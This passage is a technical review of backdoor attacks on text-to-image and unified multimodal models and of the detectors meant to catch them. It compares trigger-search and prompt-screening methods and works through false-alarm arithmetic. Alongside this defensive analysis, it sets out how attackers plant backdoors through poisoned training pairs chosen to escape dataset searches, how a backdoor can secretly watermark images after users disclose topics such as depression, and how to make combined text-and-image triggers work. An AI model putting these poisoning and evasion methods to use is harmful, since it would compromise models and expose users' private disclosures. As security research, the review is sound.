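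Removing the trigger doesn't necessarily repair the rest of the model. Chen and Zhu argue that erasing a trigger word leaves the drift in the text encoder unchanged, because the edit changes the response to that word and not to the target's neighbours. This follows from the edits' design, and a checker can test it by measuring the drift again afterwards. Chen and Zhu suggest training the encoder back towards a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

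### When the search finds nothing

A failed search can mean that no backdoor exists, that the optimiser missed one, or that the method could never have found it. The table lists the kinds of backdoor that each method cannot find.

| Method | What the checker needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah, by An and colleagues | Weights, and clean models for the thresholds | Prompt, semantic and style triggers; complex noise triggers; targets with varied pictures |
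| TERD, by Mo and colleagues | Weights | Prompt, semantic and style triggers; complex noise triggers and those that resemble ordinary noise |
| PureDiffusion, by Truong and Le | Weights, or partial knowledge of the model | Backdoors in the text encoder |
| Diff-Cleanse, by Jiang and colleagues | Weights | Prompt triggers; targets that look like noise or a blank picture |
| DIFFDEFEND, by Yang and colleagues | Weights, and clean models for the thresholds | Prompt triggers; noise triggers whose effect isn't proportional to their size |
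| Semantic drift, by Chen and Zhu | A clean copy of the text encoder | Backdoors in the denoiser; many object targets; Textual Inversion |
| Backdoor Sentinel, by Wang and colleagues | Noise logs and 500 clean prompts | Any trigger that nobody has used |

A negative result should reassure a checker mostly to the extent that the search method covers the likely triggers. Suppose a checker puts the chance of a backdoor at 2% and runs a search that finds 99% of noise triggers and no prompt triggers. If every possible backdoor would use a noise trigger, a negative result lowers the chance to about 0.02%. For a text-to-image model, the checker might think only one backdoor in ten would use a noise trigger. The same result then lowers the chance only to about 1.8%, because the search can't find the other nine.

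The first case also assumes that the 99% applies to the suspect model, which is doubtful given how much Elijah's and TERD's results varied with the trigger. A checker can test this by planting known backdoors in a clean model of the same design, including some with complex triggers and low poison rates, and running the same search on it. If the search misses them, finding nothing in the suspect model is very weak evidence that it is clean.

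## Screening prompts and outputs in use

An operator who has searched a model for backdoors and found none can still check each request as it comes in. When someone uses a backdoor, the trigger is in the request, so the operator doesn't have to guess it as they would with trigger inversion.

The detector DisDet catches nearly all triggers in the starting noise by comparing that noise with ordinary Gaussian noise, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *T2IShield*. A prompt trigger leaves the noise unchanged, so DisDet can't detect it. Chew and colleagues reworded every prompt, which disables some prompt triggers. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* points out that rewording doesn't reliably show which prompts had a trigger.

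Some detectors for prompt triggers record the model's internal calculations, while others need only the prompts and the pictures.

### Attention maps that look alike

T2IShield uses the denoiser's cross-attention maps, one for each token in the prompt, which show how strongly each part of the picture draws on that token. With a clean prompt for a cat under an umbrella, the map for "cat" is strongest where the cat appears, and the map for "umbrella" is strongest where the umbrella appears. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps more closely resemble its own, which they call the "Assimilation Phenomenon". They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce its target.

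Their simpler test measures how much the maps differ from one another:

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$ averaged over 50 denoising steps, and $\bar M$ is the mean of all the maps. A low $F$ means the maps look alike, so the test flags any prompt whose $F$ is below a fixed threshold. A second test uses the covariance of the maps, which keeps more detail about how they vary together. It needs a classifier, which Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

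They tested both methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with another 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, using new triggers and targets. The simpler test caught 97.8% of triggered prompts in Struppek and colleagues' look-alike character attack, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. Against VillanDiffusion it caught 95.8%, but only 66.1% of its alarms were correct. If they used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each attack, as they did overall, the simpler test must have flagged about half of the clean prompts in the VillanDiffusion experiments, and the covariance test nearly a quarter.

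The covariance test also depends on which attacks its classifier was trained on. When trained only on VillanDiffusion prompts, it detected 67.6% of the look-alike triggers. An operator facing an unknown attack would likewise have to rely on a classifier trained on other attacks.

On an RTX 3080 graphics card, the two tests added 0.009 and 0.036 seconds to a generation that took 14 seconds. However, they use maps from every denoising step, so the operator has to generate the whole picture before deciding whether to release it.

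T2IShield can also look for the trigger in a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in two, generates a picture from the first half and, if that doesn't resemble the original picture, tries the second. It keeps splitting the half that produces a similar picture until one token remains. If neither half does, it dismisses the alarm. This takes about 39 seconds per prompt, which is too slow to run on every request but reasonable for a few suspicious ones. Splitting a trigger phrase such as "beautiful cat" could destroy the trigger, so the search may wrongly dismiss alarms about triggers longer than one token.

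### A word with too much influence

NaviT2I, a 2025 detector, measures neuron activations, the values that units inside the denoiser produce. According to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), it masks one token at a time and measures how much the activations change early in generation. It adjusts this change for how much the masking altered the prompt's meaning to give each token a score. It flags the prompt if one token's score is very different from the others.

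A meaningful word such as "umbrella" should affect both the meaning and the activations. A stray accented letter adds almost no meaning, but if it is a trigger, it changes what the image shows, so its score is unusually high. NaviT2I sets its threshold from clean prompts and needs no examples of triggered ones. Longer prompts should take more compute because each token needs its own run, although these runs cover only the early steps.

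*BlackMirror* retested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with eight combinations of attack and target. On average, NaviT2I caught 84.8% of triggered prompts and flagged 9.3% of clean ones. It did worst on EvilEdit, where it caught 62% of triggered prompts and flagged 18% of clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues' sentence-structure trigger is even harder for it, probably because no single word activates the backdoor. Changing any word can switch the backdoor off, so masking any token may change the activations a lot, and then no token stands out.

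### Rescaling the attention

Li and colleagues propose a detector of their own, SET, which deliberately disturbs the model and measures its response. In selected cross-attention layers, it multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a number $\lambda$ before the model converts them into shares of attention:

$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

A $\lambda$ below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a $\lambda$ above 1 concentrates it on the words that already get the most. SET records the mean squared difference between $R^\lambda$ and the normal output $R^1$. A backdoor changes how the model uses text to guide the picture, so rescaling should affect triggered prompts differently from clean ones.

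A two-word prompt shows how this could work. Suppose that in a clean prompt the first word's score is 1 higher than the second's, which gives it 73% of the attention. In a triggered prompt, the trigger's score is 4 higher than the other word's, which gives it 98%. Multiplying the scores by 0.2 reduces these shares to 55% and 69%, so the triggered prompt changes more. Multiplying them by 7 raises both shares to nearly 100%, so the clean prompt changes more. It therefore makes sense to use values of $\lambda$ both below and above 1, as SET does.

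SET uses five values between 0.2 and 20 and takes its measurements during the first five denoising steps. A small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, converts the measurements for each prompt into a point. The network also learns a sphere that contains most of the clean points, and SET flags any prompt whose point falls outside it.

Li and colleagues prove that the average responses of clean and triggered prompts separate for $\lambda$ close to 1 if the two groups differ in sensitivity. The proof assumes this difference, and SET uses values of $\lambda$ far from 1, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

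For most attacks, the test set was 1,000 captions from the COCO dataset, half of them with triggers added. The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion v1.4 as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. "Dynamic attention", a later detector by T2IShield's creators, tracks how attention changes from step to step.

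| Detector | Look-alike characters | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| Dynamic attention (DAA-S) | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

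The covariance test's 5.5% means that it ranked triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones almost every time. Its score did separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule would catch this attack but miss the first three, and an operator doesn't know which attack to expect.

SET has the best average ranking score, 95.1%, but its learned boundary classified only 64.9% of the sentence-structure prompts and 65.1% of the EvilEdit prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The EvilEdit result is also hard to interpret because all the triggered prompts mentioned a cat and the clean ones were general captions, so a detector could score well partly by recognising requests for cats.

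SET's results also varied greatly with the number of clean training prompts. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, but 61.8% with 800, 44.5% (worse than guessing) with 1,200, and 70.1% with 1,500. Li and colleagues suggest that too many clean examples make the sphere too large, but this doesn't explain why 1,500 worked better than 1,200. An operator with no triggered prompts to test on couldn't tell which number works.

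Li and colleagues give no running time. Five rescaled runs of five steps each would add 25 denoising steps, or about half the computation of a 50-step generation. Unlike T2IShield, SET could block a prompt before the model finishes the picture.

### Pictures that stay the same

The detector in *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is designed for an operator who sees only prompts and pictures. It adds a different unrelated phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to each of several copies of a prompt and generates a picture from each version. An image encoder then measures how similar the pictures are. UFID flags the prompt if their overall similarity exceeds a threshold set with clean prompts.

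Adding "Iron Man" to a clean prompt should change the picture noticeably, but it should make little difference if the prompt contains a trigger that makes the model ignore everything else. Guan and colleagues support this with a proof that assumes clean pictures vary more than triggered ones. That assumption is reasonable for a backdoor that always produces the same image, but it may not hold for one that only changes a dog into a cat.

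On Stable Diffusion v1.4, UFID's AUROC was 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion, about 90% for Struppek and colleagues' target-prompt backdoors, 87% for their attribute backdoors, and 81% or 82% for personalisation backdoors. For unconditional models, UFID makes small random changes to the starting noise instead of adding phrases, and its AUROC was between 96% and 100% for TrojDiff and BadDiffusion.

Later tests of UFID were much less favourable. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.9% for VillanDiffusion, but only 37.4% for look-alike characters, 28.7% for BadT2I and 13.7% for the sentence-structure trigger. Measurements in *BlackMirror* help to explain the BadT2I result. With VillanDiffusion, the average similarity between pictures was 0.94 for triggered prompts and 0.82 for clean ones, but with BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor the figures were 0.757 and 0.748, too close for a threshold to separate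 reliably. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID performs less well when triggered pictures are as varied as clean ones.

They recommend four altered prompts, so the model makes five pictures for each request instead of one. They consider the delay acceptable because modern samplers need few steps, but a busy service would still have to pay to generate the extra pictures.

### Comparing the request with the picture

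BlackMirror also needs only prompts and pictures, but it looks for mismatches between them. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A multimodal model lists the objects in the picture five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three lists. If a user asks for a dog in an umbrella and gets a cat, as in BadT2I's example, the umbrella matches, but BlackMirror treats the missing dog and the unexpected cat as suspicious.

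Ordinary generators also often add trees or furniture that nobody requested. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the matching objects from the prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether the discrepancy persists. The cat should still appear without an umbrella in the prompt if a trigger caused it, while a tree that the model happened to add will probably disappear. This second stage reduced the average share of clean prompts that BlackMirror flagged from 93% to 15%.

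The multimodal model answers separate questions about whether any area looks like a pasted-in patch and whether the image has any of six named styles. An alarm from any of the three checks flags the prompt.

The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and attacks from the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of triggered prompts caught, then the share of clean prompts flagged.

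| Attack and target | BlackMirror | UFID |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 90.0% / 14.3% | 76.0% / 52.0% |
| EvilEdit, object | 85.7% / 10.3% | 66.7% / 37.9% |
| Personalisation, object | 95.7% / 0% | 73.9% / 51.9% |
| Look-alike character, object | 100% / 4.0% | 100% / 60.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 100% / 28.1% | 83.3% / 0% |
| BadT2I, patch | 96.0% / 16.0% | 84.0% / 60.0% |
| Look-alike character, style | 100% / 20.0% | 64.5% / 68.4% |
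| BadT2I, style | 96.0% / 28.0% | 88.0% / 60.0% |
| Average | 95.4% / 15.1% | 79.6% / 48.8% |

The text of *BlackMirror* puts the false alarm rate for object replacement below 5%, but these results show 14.3% and 10.3% for two of the four object attacks. The test was also small. The paper describes 200 prompts for each setting, but BlackMirror's percentages fit a test of about 50 prompts, roughly half of them clean. The 0% for personalisation backdoors probably means no false alarms in 27 clean prompts. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean prompts would get that result about 6% of the time.

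BlackMirror's averages were similar on a second set of targets, where it caught 90.1% of triggered prompts and flagged 11.0% of clean ones. It caught only 52% with one of these targets, a BadT2I backdoor that replaces a motorbike with a bike. The two objects look alike and have similar names, so the models that compare the lists may have counted them as a match.

BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per request on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, compared with 24.0 seconds for UFID. Generating the extra pictures takes most of this time.

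BlackMirror's design also means it can miss some attacks. A biased picture of a doctor contains everything the user asked for, so BlackMirror finds no discrepancy. It may also miss an added style that isn't one of the six. The second stage assumes that the matching objects are unrelated to the trigger, which may be false for a semantic trigger. If the backdoor needs a cat, a butterfly and a yard, removing the yard can switch it off, and BlackMirror would then classify a real attack as an ordinary mistake.

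### Why most alarms would be false

These tests used roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but in a real service almost every prompt is clean. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 prompts contain a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and flags 5% of clean ones. The assumed 5% is lower than BlackMirror's average false alarm rate.

| | Triggered prompts | Clean prompts | Total |
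|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct:

$$\frac{95}{50{,}090}\approx0.19\%$$

After an alarm, a trigger is 19 times more likely to be present than before, but the chance is still only about one in 500. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

Automatic blocking would therefore refuse about 526 legitimate requests for every triggered one it stopped. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one clean prompt in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was that low, a tester would have to run more than 30,000 clean prompts without a false alarm. Wang and colleagues tested 3,000 clean prompts, and Li and colleagues tested about 500 for most attacks.

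Reviewing all 50,090 alarms by hand would take about 417 hours at 30 seconds each. A second detector can shorten the list. If BlackMirror performed at its average rates on the flagged prompts, it would keep about 91 of the 95 triggered ones and 7,500 of the clean ones. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Just over 1% of the remaining alarms would be correct, which is still far too few for automatic blocking. Running BlackMirror on the flagged prompts would take about 355 hours, compared with almost ten months for the full million on the same two cards.

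An operator who has a trusted model can send it flagged requests instead of refusing them. A false alarm then leads to one extra generation, and the user still gets a picture. This works best if the trusted model can do the same job, but it may not be able to if the operator chose the suspect model for a special ability.

Some attackers design backdoors specifically to suppress the signals that these detectors use, so the published detection rates may be too optimistic.

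The number of alarms alone wouldn't reveal the backdoor in this example, because the count of false alarms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 218, more than twice the number of correct alarms. Reviewers should instead group the alarms by shared words and by unexpected content in the pictures. If false alarms were independent, five clean prompts with the same rare word would all raise alarms only about once in three million times. In practice, a harmless word may repeatedly set off the detector, so a reviewer should also run the grouped prompts through a clean copy of the model. If the strange content appears only in the suspect model's pictures, the operator should stop using that model, because a detector that catches 95% of triggered prompts still misses one in 20.

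## Triggers that span text and image

When a model handles both text and images, an attacker can split a trigger between them, or put the trigger in one and the result in the other. Researchers call both kinds of backdoor "multimodal", but they behave differently and require different tests.

### Three arrangements under one name

A combined trigger works only when its text and image parts are both present. An either-part trigger works when at least one part is present. In a cross-modal effect, the trigger is in one modality and the attacker's result appears in another.

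Suppose a trigger combines the word "mignneko" in the text with a stop sign in the uploaded picture. The table shows what a backdoored editing model should return for each input. Its last column shows modality collapse, in which a trigger meant to require both parts comes to depend on only one, in this case the text.

| Input | Combined trigger | Either-part trigger | Collapse onto text |
|---|---|---|---|
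| Neither part | Normal edit | Normal edit | Normal edit |
| Text part only | Normal edit | Target | Target |
| Image part only | Normal edit | Target | Normal edit |
| Both parts | Target | Target | Target |

The bottom row is the same in every column, so a success rate measured only with both parts present can't show which kind of backdoor a model has.

The arrangements also differ in how often users set them off by accident. Suppose one request in 1,000 happens to contain the text part, one in 1,000 happens to contain the image part, and the two are unrelated. A trigger that requires both parts then goes off by accident once in a million requests, while one that requires only either part goes off about once in 500. However, the attacker must control both inputs to use the trigger that requires both parts.

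*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* is about BadT2I, whose trigger is in the prompt alone. "Multimodal" in the title describes the poisoned training examples, each of which pairs a picture with a caption. In a loose sense, every prompt trigger in a text-to-image model has a cross-modal effect, because the model's only output is a picture. The term "cross-modal" is more useful for models that produce both text and pictures.

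### From a word to a picture to an answer

*Token by Token, Compromised* presents ToBAC, an attack on unified autoregressive models, in which every text or image token becomes part of the input for the next. If a trigger word makes the model draw an altered picture, that picture is still in the context when the model goes on to write, and it can act as a trigger for the text.

In one example, the trigger is the word "cool" in a user's request for a picture. The model adds smoking to the picture, then writes accompanying text that includes a phrase the attacker chose. Together, the picture and text may be more convincing than either would be alone.

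An attacker who only supplies data can plant this backdoor with two kinds of training pair. One pairs a prompt containing the trigger word with a picture containing something such as a logo. The other pairs that same picture with the attacker's text. The shared picture links the trigger word to the attacker's text, but no example contains both, so a search of the dataset for the two together would find nothing. Altering 1% of the training examples was enough to plant the backdoor.

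An attacker who controls the training can use a clean copy of the model as a teacher, as BadT2I does. Leaving out a term for predictions made without a prompt, the loss for the first step is

$$L_{\text{hook}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_j(\cdot\mid c_{ta})\,\big\Vert\,p_{\theta,j}(\cdot\mid c_{tr})\big)$$

Here $p^*_j$ is the teacher's probability distribution for the $j$-th of $m$ image codes, given a prompt that names the target, such as "a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster". The altered model's distribution, $p_{\theta,j}$, comes from the same prompt with the trigger word in place of the brand. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions agree. A second loss links the altered picture $\tilde v$ to the attacker's text $s$:

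$$L_{\text{link}}=-\sum_i\log p_\theta(s_i\mid\tilde v,s_{<i})$$

This is the standard next-word prediction loss, with the altered picture in the context. Other loss terms preserve the model's normal pictures and answers.

The researchers tested the attack on two open models, Liquid and Janus-Pro. Each cell in the table gives three numbers: the share of triggered requests that produced the target in the picture, in the text, and in both. Clean prompts set off none of these backdoors.

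| Attacker's access | Trigger and target | Liquid | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | "proud", rainbow flag | 58.8% / 79.2% / 48.4% | 91.0% / 98.9% / 90.3% |
| Data only | "freedom", anarchy symbol | 59.4% / 94.8% / 57.2% | 78.9% / 99.8% / 78.8% |
| Data only | "smart", pear logo | 32.8% / 69.6% / 28.3% | 21.7% / 32.4% / 20.3% |
| Training | "proud", rainbow flag | 58.2% / 93.4% / 57.8% | 41.3% / 88.2% / 35.0% |
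| Training | "cool", smoking | 68.4% / 78.2% / 65.1% | 45.3% / 69.6% / 39.4% |
| Training | "tasty", McDonald's | 45.8% / 82.6% / 43.3% | 48.9% / 78.3% / 41.1% |

The trigger word doesn't need to be related to the target. With "pillow" as the trigger for smoking, Liquid produced both results 66.2% of the time, compared with 66.8% for "tobacco".

### Does the picture really cause the text?

To test the role of the altered picture, the researchers trained the model to connect the trigger word directly to the attacker's text, without the picture. For the rainbow flag with poisoned data, joint success fell from 48.4% to 14.8% in Liquid and from 90.3% to 22.7% in Janus-Pro. When they instead paired the text with unrelated pictures, joint success was 36.2% in Liquid and 58.8% in Janus-Pro, but clean prompts also set off the backdoor in 11.0% and 13.3% of cases. The altered picture therefore seems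 to make the attack more reliable and more selective.

A picture can also start the chain at its second step. When given 300 pictures of the anarchy symbol with no trigger word, some from the web and some from another generator, a poisoned Janus-Pro wrote the attacker's text for 84% of them. So for text output, ToBAC behaves like an either-part trigger, because the word or the symbol is enough. The paper also argues that the attacker's text could in turn trigger a new altered picture, but the 84% covers only the step from picture to text.

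The rates in the table are weaker evidence for the chain than they appear. *Token by Token, Compromised* points out that joint success in Liquid and Janus-Pro stays close to the success rate for the picture alone, and takes this to mean that an altered picture usually carries through to the text. But the two rates will be close whenever the attacker's text appears almost every time, whatever causes it. It is better to compare the joint rate with the product of the separate picture and text rates, which is the joint rate expected if the two were unrelated. For Liquid's rainbow flag with poisoned data, this is $0.588\times0.792=46.6\%$, close to the observed 48.4%. For Janus-Pro's flag after altered training, it is 36.4%, slightly above the observed 35.0%. The pear logo in Janus-Pro gives clearer evidence that the two are related, with 20.3% observed and 7.0% expected.

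One possible reason, suggested in the paper, is that traces of the target too faint for the classifier to detect can still set off the text. The classifier would then count many pictures as failures even though they had passed the trigger on.

The attack was much less effective on a third unified model, Anole. With poisoned data, the joint rate was 15.4% for the flag and 0.8% for the anarchy symbol. After altered training, it was about 3% for two targets, the rate expected by chance, so planting both halves of the backdoor does not guarantee that they work together.

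A developer can also disrupt this chain by training the model on image-text pairs in both directions, text to picture and picture to text. When Liquid was trained this way on the poisoned pairs, joint success fell from 48.4% to 0% for the flag, from 57.2% to 2.4% for the anarchy symbol and from 28.3% to 7.8% for the pear. The model now has to predict both the original prompt and the attacker's text from the altered picture, and these two targets conflict. This defence can leave the backdoor in the picture intact, and it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

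### An earlier remark hidden in a later picture

A trigger in the text can also have an invisible effect on the image. In *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) backdoored OmniGen2 and BAGEL, two unified models that generate images by diffusion. The trigger is something the user disclosed earlier in the chat, such as having depression. When the user later asks for an unrelated picture, the model adds a watermark that people can't see but the attacker's decoder can read. The attacker needs only the picture, which the user might post online, so the attack works even if the model runs entirely on the user's own computer.

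The watermark is a small change $\delta$ to the picture's latent, so the triggered model's target is $z+\delta$ where the clean one would produce $z$. The watermark encodes a fixed 48-bit string for each topic, so it can reveal that the topic came up but not what the user said about it. Training keeps the model's behaviour after neutral chats close to that of a clean copy. When Braun and colleagues removed this part of the loss, FID rose by about 105, so quality scores would have revealed the backdoor.

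They tested 13 topics, with disclosures worded differently from those in training and up to three neutral exchanges before the request for a picture. They set the decoder to flag 1% of pictures from neutral chats. On COCO prompts, it detected every disclosure of depression in OmniGen2 and at least 94.2% in BAGEL. Detection rates were lower for other topics. For pregnancy in OmniGen2, the rate was between 58.6% and 80.4%, and the overall average was 70.0%.

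False alarms are a problem for this attacker, as they are for an operator who screens prompts. If one chat in 100 mentions depression, a decoder that catches all of them and flags 1% of the rest will be wrong about half of the chats it flags. Several marked pictures from the same person would be much stronger evidence than one.

Information from earlier in a chat can also leak into later images without an attacker. In the unmodified OmniGen2, an earlier mention of pregnancy visibly affected some later pictures, while unmodified BAGEL showed almost no such effect. This kind of influence is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Braun and colleagues recommend that users start a new chat after discussing anything sensitive, which removes the disclosure from the model's context.

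### Measuring what each part contributes

ToBAC and the hidden watermarks each start from a trigger in one modality. When a trigger has a text part and an image part, the checker needs to know how much each one contributes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, devised two measures for this. Both start from a score for each of the four possible inputs:

$$v=\cos(z,z_{\text{target}})-\cos(z,z_{\text{clean}})$$

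where $z$ is CLIP's vector for the model's output, $z_{\text{target}}$ its vector for the target and $z_{\text{clean}}$ its vector for the normal result. The score is positive when the output looks more like the target. Write $v_0$ for the score with no trigger, $v_I$ with the image part, $v_T$ with the text part and $v_{IT}$ with both.

The first measure, Trigger Modality Attribution, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It averages what a part adds when it comes alone and what it adds when the other part is already there:

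$$\phi_I=\tfrac12(v_I-v_0)+\tfrac12(v_{IT}-v_T),\qquad \phi_T=\tfrac12(v_T-v_0)+\tfrac12(v_{IT}-v_I)$$

The two attributions always add up to $v_{IT}-v_0$, the whole effect of the trigger. The other measure, Cross-Trigger Interaction, is the effect of the two parts together minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$X=v_{IT}-v_I-v_T+v_0$$

Suppose the four scores are −0.50 with no trigger, −0.49 with the image part, 0.45 with the text part and 0.45 with both. Then

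$$\phi_I=\tfrac12(0.01)+\tfrac12(0)=0.005,\qquad \phi_T=\tfrac12(0.95)+\tfrac12(0.94)=0.945$$

and $X=0.45+0.49-0.45-0.50=-0.01$. The text does nearly all the work. The next table compares this case with ideal versions of the other arrangements.

| Backdoor | $v_0$ | $v_I$ | $v_T$ | $v_{IT}$ | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse onto text | −0.50 | −0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.945 | −0.01 |
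| Combined trigger | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Either-part trigger | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.475 | −0.95 |

Attribution reveals a collapse but gives the same result for a combined trigger and an either-part trigger, which only the interaction can distinguish. The interaction is strongly negative for a perfect either-part trigger, because once one part has produced the target, adding the other has no further effect. A negative interaction therefore does not by itself mean that the attack has gone wrong.

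### Collapse in an editing model

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to the editing model InstructPix2Pix. They fine-tuned it on CelebA faces with three trigger pairs: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". The individual triggers come from Chou and colleagues' experiments. The target was a fixed image.

The experiments used two kinds of poisoned data. The either-part data had three equal groups of altered examples, containing the text part of the trigger, the image part or both, and all three groups trained the model to produce the target. In the both-parts data, every altered example contained both parts. The poison rates were 1%, 5% and 10%. In the either-part data the rate applies to each group, so at 10% nearly a third of the training set was altered.

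Each cell in the table gives the results for 1%, 5% and 10%, in that order.

| Trigger pair | Poisoned data | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | Either part | 0.009 / 0.006 / 0.034 | 0.955 / 0.974 / 0.887 | −0.019 / −0.009 / −0.067 |
| White box, "mignneko" | Both parts | 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.004 | 0.937 / 0.953 / 0.975 | −0.006 / −0.009 / −0.010 |
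| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | Either part | 0.111 / 0.120 / 0.140 | 0.833 / 0.738 / 0.747 | −0.201 / −0.217 / −0.146 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | Both parts | 0.093 / 0.106 / 0.107 | 0.853 / 0.891 / 0.895 | −0.182 / −0.219 / −0.215 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | Either part | 0.004 / 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.969 / 0.928 / 0.958 | −0.011 / −0.009 / −0.011 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | Both parts | 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.983 / 1.003 / 1.004 | −0.009 / −0.010 / −0.010 |

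The text part of the trigger dominated in all 18 settings, even at higher poison rates and with both kinds of poisoned data. Someone who tested these models only with both parts present would see a working backdoor and could easily mistake its trigger for a combined one.

It follows from the two measures that the image part raises the score by $\phi_I-X/2$ on its own and by $\phi_I+X/2$ when added to the text part. For the white box with 5% both-parts data, the image part had almost no effect in either case. The unrounded results give increases of 0.0088 on its own and 0.0002 when added to the text part, out of a total effect of 0.958.

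Eyeglasses, by contrast, raised the score by 0.216 on their own when 5% of the data contained both parts of the trigger. That is about a fifth of the full effect, although they added nothing once "anonymous" was in the prompt. Wang and colleagues call the image trigger's contribution negligible for all pairs, which is too strong for this one. But some of the 0.216 may not come from the backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained the model to return the input picture unchanged on clean examples, and a faithful copy of a face with added glasses scores higher simply because it looks less like the normal result. They do show a case in which eyeglasses alone produced the target, so they sometimes worked without the text, and success rates for all four inputs would show how often.

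When Wang and colleagues trained models with only one kind of trigger, the image parts worked, though less often than text. The white box succeeded 77.6% of the time, the stop sign 69.8% and the eyeglasses 60.9%, while each text trigger succeeded 99.6% of the time. The image parts lost nearly all their effect only when models were trained with image and text triggers together.

### What nobody taught the model

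The both-parts data can't show whether a combined trigger is hard to plant, because it contains only clean examples and examples with both parts, which are the top and bottom rows of the table of arrangements. In those rows, a combined trigger, an either-part trigger and a collapsed one give identical results, so they fit the training data equally well. The data includes no normal edits for "mignneko" without a white box, so a model that ignores the box makes no mistakes in training, and the text was easier to learn.

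To teach the model to require both the text and image parts of the trigger, an attacker would need training examples that pair each part alone with a normal output. SemBD, which uses a semantic trigger, needed similar training on fragments of its trigger sentence.

The results with either-part data are better evidence of collapse, because that data included examples in which the image part alone led to the target. Ideally, the attributions would have been equal and the interaction near −0.95. Instead, the model learned the text examples and mostly failed to learn the image ones.

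Wang and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. Text may give a stronger and more consistent training signal, so the model learns it first, and fine image details may get lost when the model combines the image with text. The first cause is enough to explain the both-parts results, because once the text part works, learning the image part no longer reduces the training error. It is less convincing for the either-part data, where examples with only the image part keep producing errors until the model learns them.

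The copying task may also have favoured text triggers. An image trigger has to override the model's tendency to return the picture it receives, while the caption has little other use in that task. But if the models with only image triggers learned the same task, this can't be the whole explanation, because those triggers worked fairly well. All the evidence comes from one model and one set of faces, so the balance between text and image triggers could be different in a model that has to follow real editing instructions.

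The collapse makes such a backdoor easier to use because the attacker needs to control only the prompt. It also lets a checker find the backdoor by testing prompts with an ordinary picture.

### An attempt to make both parts necessary

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the same collapse in *TrojanEdit* and claim to have prevented it. They also attacked InstructPix2Pix, using a small white square in the picture and an exclamation mark in the instruction as the two parts of the trigger. To keep the text from dominating, they adjust how much each modality's gradient contributes to training. The table gives the attack success rates with and without this balancing.

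| Parts present | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0% | 0% |
| Text only | 96.45% | 0% |
| Both | 96.35% | 98.83% |

Success rates can replace the CLIP scores in Wang and colleagues' measures. If clean inputs never produce the target, the model without balancing has an image attribution of −0.05 percentage points, a text attribution of 96.4 and an interaction of −0.1, which shows a complete collapse onto the text trigger. With balancing, the image and text parts each have an attribution of 49.4 and the interaction is 98.8, almost exactly what an ideal combined trigger would give.

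The difference matters a lot with this trigger because people often type exclamation marks. Without balancing, an ordinary user who wrote "Make it snow!" would probably see the target.

These are the right inputs to test, and the results are what an attacker would want, but the explanation for them is much less satisfactory. Guo and colleagues try to prove that the stronger modality suppresses learning from the weaker one during training. They show that a ratio comparing the two is at most $1/\gamma$, then conclude that it tends to zero, which does not follow for a fixed $\gamma$. If $\gamma=4$, the ratio could stay at 0.25 throughout training, and the weaker part would learn more slowly but would still learn. The paper's abstract and body are also inconsistent about which modality is stronger, though the success rates suggest it is text.

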